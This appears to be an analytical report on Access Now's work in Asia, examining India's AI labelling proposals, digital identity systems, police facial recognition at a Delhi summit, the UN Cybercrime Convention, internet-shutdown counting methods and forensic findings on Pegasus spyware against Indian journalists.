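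### Labels on AI-generated content

The May 2026 submission on India's IT Rules is mostly about the ministry's power over online speech, but it has a short passage on AI. MeitY proposed that synthetic images and video carry a clearly visible label for as long as they are on screen. Chima, Maheshwari and Faiz Naeem welcomed the aim but opposed the rule. They argued that a labelled video may be only partly artificial, and that a wholly artificial one may appear without a label because people with some technical skill can alter a watermark. Viewers who learn to trust labels would then be more easily fooled by unlabelled fakes.

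This is a strong argument against treating a label as proof, but a weaker one against having labels at all, since many people who post AI images don't want to deceive anyone and would leave the label on. Access Now proposed no replacement in the submission.

The signatories were firmer on privacy. They accepted efforts to establish how content was made but insisted that a label must not contain data that could identify the person who made it. They had taken much the same position on traceability a year earlier. This protection matters most for someone who uses AI to mock a politician and wants to remain anonymous.

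### Digital public infrastructure

Chima's profile lists Access Now's October 2024 guide *A human rights-centered approach to digital public infrastructure*, which has no named author. Digital public infrastructure means state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange that other services can build on. India's best-known example is Aadhaar, an identity number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph.

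The guide's main objection is to requiring a single digital identity for access to other services, because a leak or a failed match then affects every service that relies on it. Kenya used the UN refugee agency's records to decide who could enrol in its national identity system, so a mistake in one database could shut a person out of the other. Enrolment can also become compulsory in practice without a law requiring it. Many Indian banks insist on Aadhaar although the Supreme Court ruled that mandatory linking was unconstitutional, and refugees in Jordan must have their irises scanned to buy groceries with their aid.

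Access Now wants governments to ask first whether something less intrusive would work, and then to collect only the data they need. For example, a service that checks a person's age does not need their name. Access Now also wants independent oversight of police access to the data and a paper alternative that is as easy to use as the digital version.

MeitY's committee saw the same systems as an affordable way to bring AI to very large populations. It favoured a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build legal requirements into the software. In one Indian design, personal data moves only with a digital token recording the owner's consent. The UN Development Programme also believes good design can contain the dangers, and its *How the DPG Standard and the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework* describes 18 principles for doing so. Consent tokens would stop some careless sharing of data,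 but they would not help the refugee in Jordan, who can refuse the scan only by giving up food.

India has a similar problem with food aid. In July 2025 the government began using facial recognition to identify recipients of a nutrition programme for about 47 million pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children. The app compares a woman's face with an Aadhaar photograph that may be years old, and pregnancy or illness may have changed how she looks. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) reports that by the end of the year almost half of those entitled to food had not received it. The article attributes the whole shortfall to facial recognition without separating out other causes, so the technology may account for only part of it. Even so, allowing health workers to confirm a woman's identity by hand would prevent many of these failures.

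### Police cameras at the Delhi summit

Delhi Police used AI to monitor the AI summit where Chima spoke in February 2026. Global Voices reported that police put 500 cameras in the exhibition centre and that more than 4,000 AI-enabled cameras were operating across the city. Software compared faces in live video with police databases of suspects, repeat protesters and people flagged over public order, and sent alerts to officers, some of whom wore smart glasses.

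The system looks hard to defend on *legality*. India's Supreme Court has required a legal basis for intrusions on privacy since it recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017. A 2022 law lets police collect photographs and biometric data from people they arrest, among others, but it does not plainly allow them to scan everyone who walks past a camera. MeitY's guidelines are not binding, so they cannot provide that legal basis.

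The police have a better case on *necessity*. A summit of foreign leaders is an obvious target, and officers cannot memorise thousands of faces. That justifies looking for people who pose a credible threat, but not for repeat protesters, since protest is lawful and protesting more than once is no sign of violence. The police would also have to show that accreditation, searches and ordinary guards were not enough.

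Proportionality depends on how many people the system affects and what happens to them. Cameras at the venue scan people who chose to attend a guarded event, but cameras across the city also scan residents going to work. Scanning more people also produces more mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged one face in 10,000, a million scans would produce 100 false alerts, each of which might lead an officer to stop an innocent person. The police could reduce the harm by keeping the watchlist short, having a person check each match before any stop, and quickly deleting everyone else's data. SFLC.in, an Indian legal services group quoted in the article, says there is too little public information about how long authorities keep such data or how a person can contest a false match.

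A narrow system at the venue, under a proper law, could therefore pass all three tests. The citywide search for protesters fails at least the second. It also resembles the indiscriminate biometric surveillance that Chima and his colleagues wanted Sri Lanka to ban. Signing that call for a ban is the closest he has come to a public position on police facial recognition. During his panel, he did not mention the cameras. The Internet Freedom Foundation, which he co-founded, has tracked the technology since 2020 and had recorded more than 120 government contracts by 2024.

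### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The UN General Assembly adopted the Cybercrime Convention on 24 December 2024. States that join must outlaw acts such as hacking, computer fraud and the online sexual abuse of children, and must give their police powers to preserve, search and seize electronic data. They must also help one another obtain electronic evidence, which can extend domestic surveillance across borders. This duty covers any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, even if no computer was involved.

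That definition worries human rights lawyers because each state sets its own sentences. A government that punishes criticism of its leaders with five years in prison makes it a serious crime, and can then request a critic's emails from abroad. In *Asia Pacific Region* (2025), its account of a 2025 workshop held with Access Now, the International Commission of Jurists objected that vague definitions could help governments criminalise online criticism and that safeguards such as a judge's authorisation depend on domestic law.

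Supporters can cite the treaty's text in reply. Article 6 rules out any reading that permits the suppression of human rights, and Article 24 requires investigative powers to respect proportionality. A state may also refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions. Police also need evidence from abroad, often from countries with which they have no other agreement.

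The right to refuse a request helps when the government receiving it is willing to refuse. It does little for an exile whose host government is friendly with their home government, and neither government has to tell the exile about the request. Requiring a judge to approve each disclosure would protect the exile better, but the treaty leaves states wide discretion over whether to require this.

More than 60 states signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025. Signing does not yet bind them to its duties, and the convention takes effect only 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

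By then, campaigners in Asia had turned their attention from the treaty's wording to its effects. On 25 August 2025, the International Commission of Jurists and Access Now held a workshop in Kuala Lumpur for 30 representatives of non-governmental organisations. They discussed the convention's effects once in force and how their own groups could withstand cyberattacks. The Commission named nobody from Access Now, so it is unknown whether Chima took part.

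The change of focus made sense because opponents could no longer rewrite the treaty. Governments that ratify it may have to amend their criminal procedure, and national parliaments can still require a judge's approval before police hand over data. Where parliament does what the government wants, opponents may do better to argue against ratification.

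## Counts of internet shutdowns and forensic findings on spyware

Access Now keeps its count of internet shutdowns for the #KeepItOn coalition, which had more than 366 member organisations by March 2026.

### How #KeepItOn counts a shutdown

The coalition defines a shutdown as a deliberate disruption of electronic communications that leaves people in a certain place or group unable to use them. This includes slowing a network until it is useless, blocking a platform on which people talk to each other, such as WhatsApp, and bombing the infrastructure that keeps a network running. Access Now classes blocking a news site as censorship rather than a shutdown.

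Staff collect government orders, news articles, first-hand accounts and measurements of internet traffic, and check the details by hand. They record a disruption only if it lasted more than an hour and they can attribute it to a specific cause.

Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* counts roughly one shutdown for each decision by someone in power. A government that plans a month of morning shutdowns to stop exam cheating therefore adds one to the total. A government that improvises shutdowns during a month of protests may add a dozen, even if its people spend fewer hours offline. Access Now warns that journalists can distort the data when they compare countries, but its press release *Rising and resisting in the darkness* (2026) names Myanmar "the world's leading offender" and adds seven countries to a "shame list".

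### The 2025 figures

In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, the coalition's annual report, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) count at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. The Asia Pacific region had 195 of them, or 62 percent, in 11 countries. Myanmar had 95, India 65 and Pakistan 20, which together make up 92 percent of the region's shutdowns and more than half of the world's.

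Conflict triggered 125 shutdowns worldwide, 93 of them in Asia Pacific. Myanmar's military junta imposed 76 shutdowns in total, whatever the trigger. In January 2025 it cut the internet and telephones in Tamu township during nearby air strikes. An aid worker said people there now run for underground shelters whenever the signal drops.

Unverified shutdowns in Russia could change the regional ranking. Rosson and Anthonio catalogued 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities but mention reports of hundreds to thousands more since May 2025, which the coalition is still verifying. If it confirmed 1,000 of these and counted each separately, Asia Pacific's share of shutdowns would fall from 62 percent to about 15 percent.

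The claim that 2025 was a record year is also fragile. The total rose by only 3 percent, from 304 in 2024, while Access Now was still adding platform blocks that it had missed. It counts a continuing shutdown again every year, and 75 were still running when 2025 ended, so the 2026 total began at 75. Access Now also stresses that there was a shutdown on every day of 2025, but some platform blocks last all year, so that would be true even if nobody had cut a network.

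### The Internet Society's lower count

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, runs a separate tracker called Pulse. In early 2026 its page *Internet Shutdowns* listed 96 shutdowns in 14 countries since January 2025, less than a third of the #KeepItOn total for 2025.

Both trackers use the same definition, because the Internet Society belongs to the coalition, but their criteria for inclusion differ. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* counts a platform block only if it is nationwide and affects one of the country's ten most popular services. It also requires that a shutdown affect a significant group of people, and it excludes failures caused by "malicious activity". #KeepItOn includes cyberattacks and shutdowns limited to a single village.

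By these rules, the United States is on the #KeepItOn list for 2025 because TikTok went offline there for 14 hours under a national security law, while Pulse has no shutdowns in North America. Latvia is on the 2025 list for blocking two Russian social networks in 2022.

Local knowledge may explain some of the gap. In Myanmar, #KeepItOn has partners who document cuts in individual townships, where traffic measurements are often too sparse to show them. Stricter standards of proof probably don't explain the gap, since Pulse includes unconfirmed reports and labels them as such.

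For exam-related shutdowns, however, the Internet Society's Pulse tracker has a higher count than #KeepItOn. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists 59 in 2025, mainly in Algeria, India, Iraq and Syria. #KeepItOn lists only 11 shutdowns of any kind for Algeria, Iraq and Syria together. Pulse seems to count separately many of the cuts that #KeepItOn groups together as one policy.

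The trackers agree that India has a long record of internet shutdowns. *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*, by Mitchell, reports that Pulse logged 916 shutdowns worldwide over that period, of which 404, or 44 percent, were regional shutdowns in India. Access Now uses Pulse as one of its sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be, but many of the Indian cases also rest on published government orders. Chima's premise that Indian authorities routinely turn to shutdowns is therefore sound, whichever tracker's total is used.

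### What the totals leave out

Neither total accounts for how long shutdowns lasted or how many people they affected. On Pulse, 71 percent of shutdowns lasted a day or less, but mobile internet in the Baksa district of Assam was off for 44 days in late 2025. Annobón, an island in Equatorial Guinea, has had no internet since July 2024, which counts as one shutdown in the #KeepItOn total for 2025. The Taliban's shutdowns in Afghanistan count as four, though they cut off more than 43 million people.

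Access Now records each shutdown's duration and area, so researchers can study more than the total number of shutdowns. Counting the people affected is harder. Large online platforms can often see a local shutdown in their own traffic, but the Internet Society complains that they rarely publish figures for areas smaller than a country.

A total also doesn't show who is harmed most. Human Rights Watch's *India Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities* (2023), which presents a joint report with the Internet Freedom Foundation, found that shutdowns disproportionately harm poor people who depend on state programmes for food and work, much of which the government had moved online. This is good evidence for the worry Chima expressed in Delhi about people who rely on public services, although it concerns lost connections rather than insecure AI.

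### India's fall to 65

Access Now counted at least 116 shutdowns in India in 2023 and 65 in 2025, a 44 percent fall to the lowest figure since 2017. Indian authorities probably did order fewer shutdowns. But shutdown trackers depend heavily on published orders, so a state that stopped publishing them would also appear to have improved.

In 2023 the small state of Manipur issued 44 orders to keep its internet off for nearly seven months. If Access Now counted each order separately, this blackout would make up more than a third of that year's total, and its end would explain most of the later fall.

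Fewer shutdowns need not mean a freer internet, because governments also restrict it in ways that shutdown counts don't include. In May 2025, during the conflict with Pakistan, India ordered the platform X to block more than 8,000 accounts. That December, officials in Jammu and Kashmir banned unauthorised VPNs (services that hide a user's traffic and get round blocks) for two months. Police reportedly penalised about 800 people, in some cases after searching their phones.

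India also lost first place to Myanmar in 2024, but the change in rank is weak evidence about India's own record. Myanmar's true figure is probably much higher than 95, because the war and the persecution of activists make shutdowns there hard to document. Indian courts have ordered officials to publish their shutdowns, and a government that obeys such an order can look worse in the counts than one that hides them.

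### *Anuradha Bhasin* and the suspension rules

Chima's fullest statement on shutdowns is a submission to India's telecommunications department dated 27 September 2024, which he signed with Shruti Narayan and Namrata Maheshwari. Quotations on the subject from him alone are hard to find. Maheshwari expressed a view close to his in Access Now's March 2026 press release on the region, arguing that governments cannot sincerely champion innovation while denying millions of people access to the digital world.

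The submission relies on *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2020. Bhasin, a newspaper editor, had challenged the blackout that the government imposed on Jammu and Kashmir when it revoked the region's autonomy in August 2019. The court held that the Constitution protects speech and business on the internet, so any suspension must be proportionate. It also prohibited indefinite suspensions and told governments to publish their orders so people could challenge them.

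Access Now (2024) describes this as recognition of a right to access the internet. The passage it quotes is narrower, because it protects what people do online but does not require anyone to connect them. This distinction matters little in a shutdown, because cutting the connection also stops the protected speech.

The Internet Society puts the Kashmir shutdown at more than 550 days, which means it continued for over a year after the judgment. Manipur's 44 orders later showed that a government could keep people offline for months while staying within a time limit on each order.

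The department's 2024 draft rules capped an order at 15 days but did not stop officials from issuing another. Chima and his colleagues wanted to forbid a new order in the same area until an independent, public review had assessed the effects of the last one. A review that consults everyone affected could take months, so this would end most shutdowns after 15 days even if the violence was continuing. Requiring a judge to approve each extension would address Manipur's practice of issuing one order after another while still allowing longer shutdowns in a real emergency.

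The signatories also asked that each shutdown order state its aim and explain why no alternative would achieve it. These requests are easier to defend because the government's own draft rules on intercepting messages, published at the same time, already required officials to consider other means. Officials need to make this check before the cut because most shutdowns end within a day. Courts can act quickly, as the High Court of Jharkhand did over a 12-hour cut that September, but people who have lost a day's wages have no established way to claim compensation.

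The signatories also objected that the committees reviewing shutdown orders consist entirely of government officials. The Calcutta High Court had found that one committee approved an order for reasons unrelated to the order's contents. The signatories asked for at least two members from outside the executive and for the committees' decisions to be published. PRS Legislative Research agreed in its *Rules and Regulations Review* that not requiring publication might conflict with the Supreme Court's directions.

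The submission is milder than the campaign. Rosson and Anthonio write that "not a single shutdown is acceptable", whereas Chima signed a document on how officials should order and review shutdowns. He may also want them abolished. A lawyer answering a consultation on draft rules has good reason to ask for better rules, and the submission leaves open whether the government should keep the power to order shutdowns.

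### The public order defence

Indian officials say shutdowns save lives by stopping rumours that lead to violence. In August 2023 authorities cut the internet in parts of Haryana during fighting between Hindus and Muslims that killed at least six people. Online posts had made the violence worse, according to The Star's *Internet out* (2023). A year earlier, the foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, had dismissed the "big song and dance" about shutdowns and asked what he could say to people who thought cutting the internet was more dangerous than losing lives.

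An internet shutdown of a few hours in one district is easy to justify if it prevents killings. Tanmay Singh of the Internet Freedom Foundation correctly replied that disinformation also spreads offline, but slowing a rumour might give the police time to arrive first. A stronger objection is that a shutdown also stops people from checking the rumour, calling for help or finding out which roads are safe.

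The count of shutdowns can't show whether they prevent more violence than they cause. Officials cut the internet where they already expect trouble, so places with shutdowns would have more violence than others even if every shutdown reduced it. A fair test would compare districts with similar tensions, some that lost internet access and some that didn't.

A block can itself start unrest, as happened in Nepal. In September 2025 the government blocked at least 26 social media platforms that had not met new registration rules. Mass protests followed, the authorities responded with lethal force, and more than 75 people died. The government lifted the block within days. Because this block was nationwide and imposed in peacetime, it is weak evidence about the effects of a short local shutdown during a riot.

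The defence also doesn't apply to many shutdowns. Human Rights Watch reported that Punjab cut mobile internet across the state for three days in March 2023 while police looked for one separatist leader. Shutdowns to prevent exam cheating have nothing to do with violence, and students can still cheat with an earpiece and an ordinary phone call. The state holds the police records that could show whether shutdowns work against riots. It should have to publish them before asking people to accept another shutdown, and the reviews that Chima and his colleagues requested would be a good place to do so.

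### What a forensic examination can establish

Commercial spyware is harder to count than internet shutdowns because it is designed to go unnoticed. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, explains that the spyware enters a phone through software flaws, often ones the manufacturer has not yet discovered. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, which says it sells only to governments.

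An examiner compares a phone's records with traces left by earlier infections, such as the names of hidden programs or the addresses of servers that deliver the spyware. A match can show which product attacked the phone and often when, but usually not who ordered the attack. A clean result is weaker evidence than a match, because phones keep some records only briefly and spyware can delete its traces.

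In 2021 an international group of journalists investigated a leaked list of telephone numbers believed to be of interest to NSO's clients. Amnesty International's Security Lab found that Pegasus had targeted 37 phones, 10 of them belonging to Indians, according to Mainstream Weekly. The list included the numbers of more than 40 Indian journalists, but a number's presence on it did not prove that anyone had attacked the phone. The lab confirmed infections for five Indian journalists, including Siddharth Varadarajan and M.K. Venu, the two founding editors of The Wire whose numbers were on the list.

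Sushant Singh, another of the five, writes on India's relations with China and Pakistan. Forbidden Stories' *Sushant Singh* dates the infection of his phone to July 2021, less than two weeks before the investigation appeared. He had the latest iPhone with the latest software, so installing updates would not have prevented the infection.

These findings are strong evidence that somebody used Pegasus against Indian journalists. If NSO sells only to governments, as it says, a government was responsible. The choice of targets suggests it was the Indian government, but a foreign government might also want to read the messages of a journalist who covers the region's rivalries. The Indian government could have settled the matter by saying whether it had bought Pegasus. It refused, citing national security, according to the Supreme Court Observer.

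On 27 October 2021 the Supreme Court appointed a technical committee, overseen by the retired judge R.V. Raveendran, to investigate. The committee took statements from the petitioners and from security experts until February 2022. That August the chief justice announced that the committee had found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined, but no conclusive proof that the malware was Pegasus, and that the government had not cooperated. These findings don't refute Amnesty's results, because the committee examined a different set of phones months later and didn't have the purchase records, which would have been more direct evidence than any phone.

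### Chima on spyware and interception

Chima had asked about those records two years before the court acted. In late 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on its users, and news organisations confirmed that Indian journalists and activists were among the targets. The minister Ravi Shankar Prasad expressed concern about the breach of privacy. Chima objected in Access Now's *India's government must establish an independent inquiry into NSO Pegasus snooping incident* that the government had not clarified "whether any government agencies have dealt with NSO Group". He said that if the government was not involved, it must set up an independent inquiry.

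He identified the right question, but the condition is odd, because an independent inquiry would be needed even more if the government *was* involved. This is the only substantial public statement on spyware under his own name that is easy to find.

The closest later document is Chima's second submission with Maheshwari and Narayan, dated 27 September 2024, on the draft rules for intercepting messages. They mainly asked that officials get a High Court's permission before any interception. The Supreme Court had declined to require this in 1996, partly because British law at the time offered other safeguards. Britain has since introduced approval by judges, as Access Now (2024) points out, so the comparison with British law now supports the request for court permission.

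They also showed how little the existing review could achieve. In 2011 the central government told Parliament that it issued 7,500 to 9,000 telephone interception orders a month. A committee meeting every two months would have at least 15,000 orders to review, which leaves less than two seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The signatories proposed replacing the committee with a single High Court judge and holding weekly meetings. In an eight-hour day, that judge would have about 15 seconds per order. The signatories did not ask for the additional judges or the large cut in orders that their proposal would need.

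The government notified its final rules on 6 December 2024, according to Obhan's *Interception Rules 2024*. A week later, the Internet Governance Project's *Privacy in Peril* (2024) criticised the new framework for significantly expanding the state's powers instead of modernising the law.

The submission does not mention spyware. Requiring a warrant for interception would control spyware only if the law also covered breaking into phones, because interception rules are mostly about what telecom companies must hand over, while spyware takes messages from the device without the company's help. The signatories also wanted to protect end-to-end encryption from any order to weaken it. That is good for security, but it gives police who want to read encrypted messages more reason to break into phones, so anyone who defends encryption also needs a position on spyware.

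A ban on spyware would protect journalists most clearly, but it would also deny police a tool against kidnappers or terrorists who use encrypted messages. A moratorium would stop sales and use until governments had proper safeguards, and its value would depend on who decided that the safeguards were good enough. Export controls leave the decision to the seller's government. For NSO, that is the Israeli government, which may care more about its relations with India than about Indian journalists. Purchasing controls would bind the buyer, for example by requiring Indian agencies to report every spyware contract to a court or a parliamentary committee.

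Chima did not choose between these options in 2019 or 2024. Purchasing controls fit his 2019 question best, since they would create a record of whether any agency had dealt with NSO, which Raveendran's committee could have demanded. But they work only if agencies report honestly, and a government that would not answer the Supreme Court might not answer a parliamentary committee either. India would do better to stop using spyware until a law requires a judge's approval for each target and gives an independent body access to the contracts.
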